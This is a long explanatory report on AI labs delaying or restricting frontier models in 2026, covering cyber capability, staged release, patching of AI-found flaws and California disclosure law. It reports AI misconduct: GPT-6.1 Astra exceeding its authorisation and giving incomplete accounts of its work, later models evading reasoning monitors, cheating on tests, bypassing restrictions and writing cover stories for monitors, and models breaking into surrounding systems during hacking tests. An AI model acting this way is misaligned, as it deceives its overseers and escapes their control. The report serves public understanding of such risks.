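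OpenAI's account is more credible than a bare mention of security would be, because the company described specific work and a disadvantage to itself. But the 7 August post contained no test scores, release date or end date for the pause. On 18 August OpenAI still did not say how many Astra tasks it had stopped, or what share of the work they made up. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether Astra was weeks or months from release.

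### From the Critical finding to the rollout

On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. In the same post, it judged the safeguards sufficient for release. The public therefore never saw a period in which OpenAI had declared a model Critical but was still working towards adequate safeguards.

The post finally gave some evidence for the August warning. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test on which Sol had been competitive with Mythos Preview. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. The flaws were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Astra did much better than Sol on this test too, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process.

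Experts then directed Astra at a well-protected browser and operating system. In the browser, it built a complete attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. Sol had not built a complete attack by itself in its own browser tests. This difference in kind supports the higher rating better than the benchmark scores do.

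OpenAI's evidence for the safeguards consisted mainly of comparisons with Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused forbidden cyber requests that used jailbreaks | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to break into surrounding systems instead of solving an assigned hacking task | 56% | 0% |

The second test imitated the conditions that led to the Hugging Face attack, with the usual protections unable to intervene. The model did much better than Sol on both tests, but the results don't establish how safe a Critical model must be. On the first test, the model failed to refuse about one request in twelve, so OpenAI also relied on filters, account checks and monitoring to catch what the model missed. OpenAI was still running a new round of attacks on the safeguards when it published its conclusion.

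OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced cyber functions first to a small group of testers, and later to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. The public version would refuse more requests. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research, explained the Critical rating to reporters the same day. OpenAI warned ordinary users that its monitors might interrupt harmless work, including long tasks unrelated to security. Users of ChatGPT or Codex might be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a task running through the API would stop.

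The rollout began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations. In its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI promised access for paying ChatGPT users and API customers "over the coming days". The launch came 27 days after the company first said it could not rule out Critical capability.

By then OpenAI had given figures for Astra's abilities, but several parts of its explanation were still vague. In its posts of August and 1 September, OpenAI set no score at which a model becomes Critical or at which its safeguards become sufficient. On 1 September it said only that the model would be available "soon", although the rollout was two days away. It did not say how many testers would get the full cyber functions or when other defenders could expect them.

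### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI confirmed that day that it was holding the model back. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour, Beaumont reported.

Persistence makes an agent more useful because it doesn't give up at the first error message. But a persistent agent that is denied a permission may also look for a way around the denial. Bloomberg later quoted a statement in which OpenAI said the agent fell short both in staying within its authorisation and in "how it communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done". The two problems make each other worse, because a user who gets an incomplete account of the work will find it harder to notice that the agent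 exceeded its authorisation.

These are alignment problems: the model did not reliably behave as its developer and users intended. OpenAI did not attribute the decision to the model's hacking ability or the risk of criminal misuse, though Beaumont's headline, "security concerns", could easily give that impression. Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) described the problems more precisely as ones of safety, alignment and authorisation, but it relied on a Reddit post about the Journal's story. Gizchina also reported that the model had been expected in October.

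In its statements to Beaumont and Bloomberg, OpenAI confirmed that the model existed and that it had held the model back, and gave a rough reason. It did not confirm the October date, name the tests the model had failed or give its scores. The phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" suggests a narrow failure, but OpenAI had not published the bar, so nobody outside the company could check how narrow the failure was.

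The case of GPT-6.1 differs from that of the first Astra mainly in the remedy. In August, OpenAI had a model with dangerous skills, and it could add filters, monitoring and access limits before releasing that same model. With GPT-6.1, the problem was the model's own behaviour. Monitoring might catch some of it, but a product that is constantly interrupted is not very useful, so the developer has reason to retrain or replace the model.

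The case also shows that one version's results guarantee little about the next version. On 1 September OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date" and singled out its tendency to stay within its authorised scope. Less than four weeks later, the update fell short on staying within scope.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to system card passages that the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model behaved about as well as the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. However, it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, a problem very similar to one of the two reasons for holding back GPT-6.1. It was also better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests, and it showed more signs of knowing it was being tested.

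GPT-6.1 may have been much worse on all these points, which would make releasing its successor consistent, but nobody can tell without GPT-6.1's scores. The system card does show that a new model does not have to match its predecessor on every alignment measure. Thezvi goes further and argues that similar scores from a more capable model mean the company is losing ground, since evaluations become more misleading as models improve.

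OpenAI later described the decision as a postponement that gave it more time to meet its safety criteria, according to Exame. "Cancelled" is the more accurate word for GPT-6.1 Astra, since customers never received a model by that name. But "postponed" is also reasonable if GPT-6.2 was largely a repaired GPT-6.1.

### Meta and Google

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on 15 September that the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Amodei had called a few days earlier for developers to slow down, and Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He seems to have meant the Muse delay as an example of a company handling the risk on its own.

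Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with limited initial access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). This was a narrower launch, like that of GPT-5.6, whereas Meta and OpenAI had postponed launches.

### OpenAI's November safety requirements

When OpenAI halted training of its most capable models in September, it said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Bloomberg wrote on 17 November that OpenAI had "only recently" resumed, after cutting off the models' internet access. Bloomberg's timing is hard to reconcile with the 11 days OpenAI gave for the halt, unless some of the work stayed paused for longer.

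On 18 November OpenAI set out permanent rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now prepares safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for the next step. According to IT之家's summary of the post, OpenAI requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training and accepts that this will slow its releases. It no longer trains frontier models in environments connected to the live internet. It also built Control Room, a system that can stop a research task from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

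Two days earlier, OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, their first assessments cover models during training and internal use, and complement OpenAI's own safety cases.

In August, OpenAI attributed its pauses to an incident and to one unusually capable model. Under the November rules, however, any frontier model may be late because the company has not yet gathered enough evidence, even if nothing has gone wrong.

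### The Axios report of 24 November

A week after the GPT-6.2 release, Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, reported the fears of OpenAI and Anthropic staff about their companies' strongest unreleased models. The models had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, her sources said. They gave two main reasons:

- Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and a more capable model gets better at passing by cheating, which can include bypassing safety restrictions.
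- Researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the monitors.

The sources disagreed about how to solve the problem. Some thought researchers could fix it, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. A middle position was to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell only products built on them. Some employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

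With more than two dozen sources, a large number for such a story, Mills is unlikely to have mistaken one person's anxiety for a wider debate. But the two companies employ thousands of people, some of the sources were outsiders, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. The report is therefore good evidence of a serious internal dispute but weaker evidence of what most staff think.

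OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the new safety requirements, which the company had already published. Anthropic's spokesperson addressed the argument more directly, telling Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". This was an objection to the middle position, and the attack on Hugging Face supported it, since unreleased models had taken part.

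In the answers Mills printed, neither company confirmed or denied that its models had hidden their reasoning, that staff had proposed ending public releases, or that any particular model was too dangerous to release. Some outside evidence supports the story's claims about the models' ability. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased research version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old. The communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, software for checking proofs, said they had verified it, according to Exame. The proof does not show that the model is hard to control. The closest published evidence for that claim is OpenAI's admission that GPT-6.2 Astra, which it did release, was sometimes better at evading monitoring than its predecessor.

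Two days before the report, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limiting the progress of the most powerful systems until developers could control them reliably. Altman praised the proposal. On 23 November OpenAI also began offering ChatGPT users a version of GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday conversation. This did not contradict the proposal, which concerned stronger models than those OpenAI was selling.

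### Anthropic's delay of 30 November

The delayed training stage that Anthropic mentioned to Mills was pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. Six days later Amodei gave a fuller account in his essay, probably of the same delay. Reports that Anthropic would release a model six weeks late had combined separate decisions:

- Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.
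- It postponed the full internal use of another frontier model.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

The six-week delay therefore applies to the start of training. A model that begins training in January will reach customers much later, and the delay does not indicate when Anthropic will resume general releases.

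Amodei called the training delay a precaution and denied that an incident had caused it or that the company had good reason to suspect one. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reported that the company had used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. The company had also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were to follow, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller-scale internal research continued, which would make up for some of the lost time.

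Anthropic also began waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop later ones. The aim is to stop a model from speeding up the creation of its successors before people have time to examine it. UNN noted that Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. He said the company might lengthen the wait.

Unlike OpenAI in August, Anthropic gave an end date for its training delay. But it kept the right to extend the delay if, in its own judgment, it had not made enough progress on safety and security by January. The table compares this case with the others whose reasons and conditions are on record.

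| Case | First source | Stated reason | Promised condition | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's open-weight model, second delay | Altman on X, 11 July 2025 | Published weights cannot be recalled | More safety tests and a review of high-risk areas | Published on 5 August 2025 |
| Astra | OpenAI, through Axios and its own post, 7 August 2026 | Possible Critical cyber capability, which OpenAI later confirmed | Safeguards suited to that capability | Rollout from 3 September, with the strongest cyber functions limited to testers |
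| GPT-6.1 Astra | Wall Street Journal, 28 September | Unauthorised behaviour and poor reporting to users | Meeting OpenAI's safety and alignment bar | Never released; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November |
| Unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic | Unnamed sources in Axios, 24 November | Staff doubted that the companies could control them | None for these models in particular | No announced decision to withhold them permanently |
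| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | Anthropic's answer to Axios, 24 November | More time for safety and security, with no incident behind it | Satisfactory progress by January | Still postponed |

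## Does releasing in stages reduce the security risk?

Restricting or delaying a model gives defenders time, but whether that makes anyone safer depends on what they do with it and whether attackers really have to wait. OpenAI first tried this approach in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator far weaker than any model it restricted in 2026.

### GPT-2 and the first staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only the smallest of its four versions, because it worried that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. The smallest version had 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November.

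OpenAI's follow-up report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), says the gaps between releases were meant to let OpenAI use what it learned from a smaller version when deciding about the next, and to give the public time to get used to doubting what it read.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's researchers monitored forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. They sorted possible abusers by skill, from curious amateurs through programmers who could build a spam tool to well-funded groups such as those working for states. On public forums they found people talking about misusing GPT-2, but no evidence that anyone was doing it. These people showed little technical understanding, and their discussions had declined by mid-May. The researchers thought press coverage of the announcement had prompted the discussions.

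Monitoring public forums reveals little about states or sophisticated criminals, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged. It also can't show that staging prevented any harm, because the forums would have been just as quiet if GPT-2 had never been very dangerous.

Critics called OpenAI's decision to release GPT-2 in stages a publicity stunt. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* quotes a more specific objection from Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, who argued that a staged release was not very useful because others could easily replicate the work, though it might set a precedent. She was right about replication, as a student in Munich reproduced GPT-2 but decided against publishing his version, and a group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to prove that it was possible. OpenAI conceded that withholding the model would not stop motivated people from replicating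 it.

### The head-start argument

In 2026 developers had a more concrete use for the time gained by a staged release than getting the public used to fake text. Project Glasswing was meant to give software companies time to repair flaws before attackers found them.

An invented example shows how much the length of the head start matters. Suppose there is a fixed set of flaws, and defenders patch half of the remaining ones every 30 days. After *t* days they have patched a share of 1 − (1/2)^(*t*/30), so a 60-day head start lets them patch 75% of the flaws and a 20-day one about 37%. Defenders patch the most flaws in the early days, and the last 20 of the 60 days add only about 15% of the total.

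Defenders' head start ends when attackers get an equal capability. This may happen after the public launch, if the public version's safeguards hold, or before it, if a less careful rival catches up. A leak can also end the head start, depending on what leaks. The table continues the example with a planned head start of 60 days and a leak on day 20.

| What leaks on day 20 | Length of the head start | Flaws closed in time |
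|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 days | 75% |
| News of the model, with no effect on rivals | 60 days | 75% |
| News that helps a rival catch up 10 days sooner | 50 days | 69% |
| Access, to people who want to attack | 20 days | 37% |
| The weights | 20 days | 37% |

The leak of Anthropic's draft announcement in March belongs in the second or third row. It did not give anyone the model or describe an unpatched flaw, but it may have encouraged competitors by revealing what was achievable. If access to a model leaks, defenders lose their head start only over the people who gain access, but after being locked out, those people will still know about any flaws they have already found. If the weights leak, defenders lose their head start over everyone with hardware that can run the model.

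### Do patches keep pace with discoveries?

Anthropic reported on 22 May that about 50 Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in roughly the first month. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

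Few partners have published how many flaws they repaired. Better figures exist for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Anthropic's dashboard (2026) gives the totals for 2 November, and Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted the numbers of reports and patches it showed in May.

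| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The share doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch also grew, from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Over these months, Anthropic sent nearly seven new reports for every new patch.

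These figures can also test the assumption that defenders patch half of the remaining flaws every 30 days. Anthropic had reported about 2,300 flaws by early September, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Eight weeks later, the dashboard showed 629 patches in total. Even if all of them were for flaws reported by early September, maintainers had patched only 27% of the 2,300, compared with more than 70% at the assumed rate. The backlog therefore halves every 120 days at best, unless Anthropic has missed many patches. At that rate, maintainers would patch 29% of the flaws during a 60-day head start and 11% during a 20-day one.

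Critics have cited a lower number. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 fixes, only 15 more than in September, and Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) repeated the total. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains why the counts differ. Anthropic's public ledger marks 217 flaws as "fixed", while the count of 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. By the broader count, maintainers patched 208 more flaws after early September. Cornelißen suspects that VulnCheck's tone is sharp because it sells data about software flaws. He also notes that neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products.

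Companies probably patch their own software faster than volunteers patch open-source software. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic attributed the speed largely to companies repairing their own code. With open-source software, somebody has to check a finding, report it to a volunteer and wait for a patch. Anthropic calls the human checking the slowest step. In May, some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to write patches. Anthropic also reported that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but if this average covers only patched flaws, it leaves out the ones still waiting.

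Some of the reports are also less valuable than they look. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but they had reviewed only about a sixth of the total. Among the published findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%, according to Garrity. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer open-source scanner, confirmed six as low severity, and had yet to assess the other nine. If many unpatched findings are minor, the low patching rate is less alarming, but Glasswing's large totals are also less significant.

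The security expert Bruce Schneier found it strange that so few flaws had patches in May, and objected to Anthropic asking for trust while withholding the details (Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic has since published details of flaws whose disclosure period has ended, but outsiders still have mostly totals and selected examples for the partners' 10,000 discoveries.

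### From a released patch to an installed one

A patch protects people only after they install it. In October, Linux kernel developers fixed a flaw, reported by Anthropic, that could let a stranger take over a server through the network. On 31 October two major Linux distributions, Ubuntu and Red Hat, were still vulnerable, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). One researcher found about 2.1 million servers with the relevant network feature exposed, and saw signs that somebody was already searching for them.

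Organisations take a median of 43 days to patch, according to Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In*, which summarises Verizon's annual data breach report. If a patch came out on day 50 of a 60-day head start, organisations would have 10 days to install it, and many would still be exposed when the head start ended.

Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. This used to take skill and time. In November Google reported that at least one group of attackers no longer needed a human to turn a new patch into a working attack, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). A programme that produces thousands of patches may therefore temporarily increase the risk to organisations that install updates slowly.

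Installing every fix at once is also risky. Hackaday reported that Microsoft released nearly 1,100 fixes in November, compared with a monthly average of around 100 in 2025. Experts and US officials told Reuters that rushed patches had caused a recent series of outages at airlines, banks and workplaces. Microsoft's outage that month doesn't fit this explanation well, because the faulty change had run without trouble for three months.

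### The comparison with coordinated disclosure

Security researchers have long given defenders a different kind of head start through coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's owner privately, then publishes the details after a deadline, usually 90 days. The deadline puts pressure on the owner to fix the flaw, and the secrecy keeps attackers from learning about it too early.

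Staged release gives defenders early access to a tool that finds flaws, much as a disclosure period gives a software owner time to fix a flaw before it is made public. But a disclosure period covers one known flaw in software with an identifiable owner, whereas Mythos could find an unknown number of flaws in almost any software. Staged release also has no customary deadline. An owner who receives a flaw report knows when the flaw will be made public, but Glasswing's participants did not know when attackers would have a comparable model.

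Researchers are now shortening their disclosure deadlines. Google's Project Zero, which made 90 days the norm, will cut its deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. For flaws Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, with extensions for maintainers who are making progress. Project Zero and Anthropic both think that other people with AI tools will soon find the same flaws, so long secrecy protects less than it used to.

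The evidence supports them. The team behind OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, has repeatedly seen researchers independently discover flaws that AI tools had already found. Anthropic's ledger listed two duplicates (flaws that someone else had reported first) in September and more than 1,600 in November. Many of the people who reported these flaws first were presumably defenders, but an attacker who found the same flaws would not have reported them.

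By the same reasoning, if other models can soon find the flaws that a restricted model finds, the head start gained by restricting it is also getting shorter. But shorter deadlines don't increase the amount of work maintainers can handle. Anthropic promises to pace its reports to what maintainers can absorb, which will be harder to do under a 30-day limit.

Details of individual flaws can also leak early, which harms defenders even if the model that found the flaw remains unreleased. In November Hackaday reported that the research firm Calif had disclosed a flaw in Java, a platform that runs many business applications, earlier than planned because the details had leaked. Java's developers released fixes the same afternoon. The same thing had happened to Calif a month earlier with a flaw in the programming language PHP.

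### Do attackers lack equal tools?

A head start does little for defenders if attackers already have a tool as good as the restricted one. AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and repair flaws, tested this possibility in April with small models, most of which anyone can download. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes the tests, which used two of the flaws Anthropic had presented as Mythos discoveries.

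The first flaw was in FreeBSD, an operating system used on many servers. One of its functions copied data from the network into a space too small to hold it. AISLE gave eight models that function and asked them to look for weaknesses. All eight found the problem, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens, compared with a starting price of $25 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

The second flaw, the 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, was much subtler. It depended on numbers so far apart that comparing them gave the wrong answer. gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two open models OpenAI published in 2025, explained the whole chain of errors, while Qwen3 32B classified the code as safe.

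AISLE made the task easier by isolating the relevant function from a huge codebase, telling the models that it handled network data, and asking directly about security. When it moved on to exploitation, it also told them which of FreeBSD's protections were missing. None of the models had to search for the flaw or build a working attack. Fort acknowledges these limits and does not claim that the models could have done Mythos's work from start to finish.

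A later check weakened the FreeBSD result further. After a reader's objection, AISLE showed six of the models the faulty function and the repaired one, three times each. All six found the flaw in the faulty version every time, but three of them also reported a flaw in the repaired version every time. Only gpt-oss-120b made no mistakes. The "eight out of eight" result is therefore less impressive, because a model that labels all code vulnerable would pass any test containing only vulnerable code.

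AISLE then built a tool that searches an entire codebase without being told where to look. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the tool found the FreeBSD flaw in repeated tests, even with a very small model. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar, an outsider, reran the tool on about 50 files with two open models. Both seemed to miss the flaw at first, but clearbluejar qualified that result after a second run. The method is promising, but the tool doesn't seem to work reliably for everyone who downloads it.

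Specialists quoted in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026) disagreed less than the debate suggested. Spencer Whitman of the security firm Gray Swan thought the hard part was finding weak points among millions of lines of code and proving that they could lead to a real attack, which Anthropic said Mythos had done by itself. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security thought smaller models might achieve similar results with more skilled users and better tools. If both are right, the restriction on Mythos mainly held back unskilled attackers.

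The gap was widest in building attacks. In an Anthropic test with flaws in Firefox, Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts and Mythos Preview produced 181. In another case, Mythos fit a long attack into a small space by splitting it across 15 network requests. When AISLE described the same problem to its small models, none proposed this, though several suggested other approaches that nobody tested. In April, defenders with Mythos had a real lead in writing exploits but a much smaller one in spotting flaws.

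Records of real attacks are harder to interpret. By November VulnCheck had linked 442 catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two of them. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but attackers would also have used few of the flaws if defenders had patched them in time. For the first half of the year, VulnCheck (2026) found that attackers had used 1.3% of the flaws found with AI, about the same rate as for flaws in general. This suggests that flaws found with AI pose some risk but don't especially attract attackers.

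### Does the access list hold?

Mythos's access list failed on its first day, 7 April, when members of a private group on the chat service Discord began using the model. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that they proved this to Bloomberg with screenshots and a live demonstration. According to Bloomberg's source, the group had used Mythos regularly since, but not for cybersecurity.

If that is true, the leak did not directly damage the head start, but only by luck, because a criminal could have used the same route. In *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, said a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the chosen companies probably had access. He was also sure that China had already obtained the model, but the only evidence he offered was that a random online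 group had done so.

Invented figures can illustrate Lindner's argument about numbers. If 200 people have access and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 18%. With 2,000 people, it is 86%. Each additional partner can patch more flaws but also makes a leak more likely. A developer can reduce this trade-off by giving each user a separate key, watching for unusual use and closing accounts quickly. The Discord group kept its access for about two weeks, so Anthropic's monitoring either failed to detect it or did not lead to action.

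Access lists have failed more completely when users received the weights themselves. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted them on 4chan, where anyone could download them. Stable Diffusion's weights had leaked in August 2022, after Stability AI gave them to researchers but before it released them to the public. Once the files spread, neither company could control who used its model, whereas Anthropic could still decide who used Mythos after it closed the unauthorised route.

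### When the new model is only slightly better

Staged release makes the least sense when a new model is only slightly more capable than those already on sale, because attackers gain little from the new model and delaying their access prevents little harm. A developer that tests a model thoroughly, blocks harmful requests and monitors for misuse may gain nothing more by also limiting who can use it. Research on GPT-2 offers some support for this view. Researchers at Cornell University, one of OpenAI's partners, found that larger versions of the model brought diminishing returns in making generated text harder for people to detect.

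One reply is that developers are not that good at testing and monitoring. A narrow release can reveal a weakness in the safeguards while only a few users can exploit it. Small improvements also add up, and even a modest one can matter a great deal if it supplies the last skill needed for an attack. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol could find the parts of a browser attack but not assemble them, while Astra could do both.

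The length of a restriction should therefore depend on how much more capable the model is than existing ones. Mythos was much better at writing exploits than earlier models, which justified a long restriction. GPT-5.6 had abilities similar to those of a model that Glasswing's participants had already used for over two months. Its 13-day preview would have been long enough to fix 26% of the flaws in the example, or 7% at the slower rate suggested by the open-source figures, and only about 20 companies took part. The preview was close to worthless as time for patching, but it is easier to defend as a last check of the safeguards.

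### Costs to those left out

Defenders without access to a restricted model still benefit from some of its discoveries. A hospital that uses Firefox receives Mozilla's 271 fixes. But the hospital cannot use the model to check software it wrote itself or bought from a small supplier, and an attacker with a similar model could. Lindner expected smaller companies to suffer most because they may be unable to keep up with AI-assisted attacks. They also tend to have fewer people to install the growing number of patches.

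Some security experts and open-source developers thought Anthropic should have released Mythos to everyone, so that every defender could use it. Far more people could then have used it to look for flaws. However, maintainers already had more reports than they could handle in May, and a general release would have brought them many more while giving attackers access too. The case for a general release is stronger for companies that can repair their own code than for open-source projects.

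Volunteers also bear a burden that the chosen partners do not. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, spent hours in May checking five "confirmed" Mythos findings, one of which turned out to be a minor flaw. Since 26 October, curl has required low- and medium-severity reports to be filed publicly because of what it called an "avalanche" of reports. Anthropic's donations help somewhat, but it takes time to find or train people who know the code.

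The choice of partners also raises questions of fairness. All 11 launch partners in Glasswing were American, although people all over the world depend on their software. Some American defenders had to wait too. According to the headline in Tech Brew (2026), the Discord group had Mythos before CISA, the US agency that helps protect civilian networks. When the government let Mythos 5 return in June, foreign partners waited longer than American ones. A foreign bank or power company may need the tool as much as an American one, because it may run the same software and face the same attackers.

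AISLE argues that the publicity could also do harm. If organisations believe that only a restricted model can find serious flaws, they may put off using the tools they can already get. AISLE sells such a tool, so it has a commercial interest in this argument. But companies patched 2,100 flaws with Opus 4.7, which suggests that waiting for access to Mythos would have been a mistake.

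## What must a developer disclose about an unreleased model?

A developer that holds a model back must tell governments something about it, but usually in confidence. The AI laws of California, New York and the European Union do not require a company to confirm a press report about a model that only its own staff use. A developer normally has to publish its first document about a particular model when outside users get access. A publicly listed company also has duties to investors, which can occasionally force it to respond to a leak.

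### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It places the heaviest duties on large frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The law has been in force since January 2026, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The table cites sections of the state's Business and Professions Code.

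| Duty | Trigger | Who receives the information | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, 22757.12(a)–(b), large developers only | Yearly review; 30 days to publish a material change and the reason for it | Everyone, on the company's website | Yes |
| Transparency report, 22757.12(c) | Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | Everyone, on the company's website | Yes, by the time of deployment |
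| Summary of risk from internal use, 22757.12(d), large developers only | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | The state's Office of Emergency Services | No |
| Incident report, 22757.13(c) | Discovering a critical safety incident: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The same office, or in the urgent case a suitable authority such as the police | No, apart from anonymised yearly totals from 2027 |

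Developers may redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, along with anything that would endanger public safety, national security or their own cybersecurity. Section 22757.12(f) requires them to describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and to keep the full version for five years. A system card counts as a transparency report if it has the required contents. For large developers, these include summaries of their risk assessments and of the role of outside evaluators.

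A limited preview normally counts as deployment, because section 22757.11(e) covers making a model available to any third party for use. The exception is access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. That exception matters for Mythos Preview, which many partners had used for weeks before Anthropic published the system card. The card was on time if those partners were mainly evaluating the model. But if they were mainly searching their own software for flaws, and the model was large enough for the law to cover, the report was due when they got access.

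Before deployment, a developer's main disclosure duty is to submit the quarterly summary of risk from internal use that California requires. In August 2025, AI Frontiers argued that the US government must require companies to disclose their most capable internal systems, how they use them and how they protect them. California's rule meets only part of this demand, because the summary goes to a state office and covers only catastrophic risk.

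The California Legislature defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The definition covers a model that gives expert help to someone making a biological weapon, but not one that helps a criminal hack a hospital step by step. It might cover a model that an attacker gives a broad goal and leaves to work alone. The law therefore covers only some of the cyber risks that developers gave as reasons for restricting models in 2026.

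The term "critical safety incident" is also narrower than it sounds. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The Discord group's use of Mythos would not have counted, since the group did not obtain the weights and apparently hurt nobody. Another category is more relevant to the events of 2026. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour. The July attack on Hugging Face is hard to classify because it began in a test designed to measure hacking skill, not to provoke deception.

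Section 22757.12(e) forbids a frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. The section exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. It matters most when reporters ask questions, since a false denial could break the rule, though declining to answer does not.

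Only the state's Attorney General can sue for these violations, and only large developers face the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), so it took in $1 million about every eight minutes. Damage to its reputation would probably deter a company more than the fine.

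### New York

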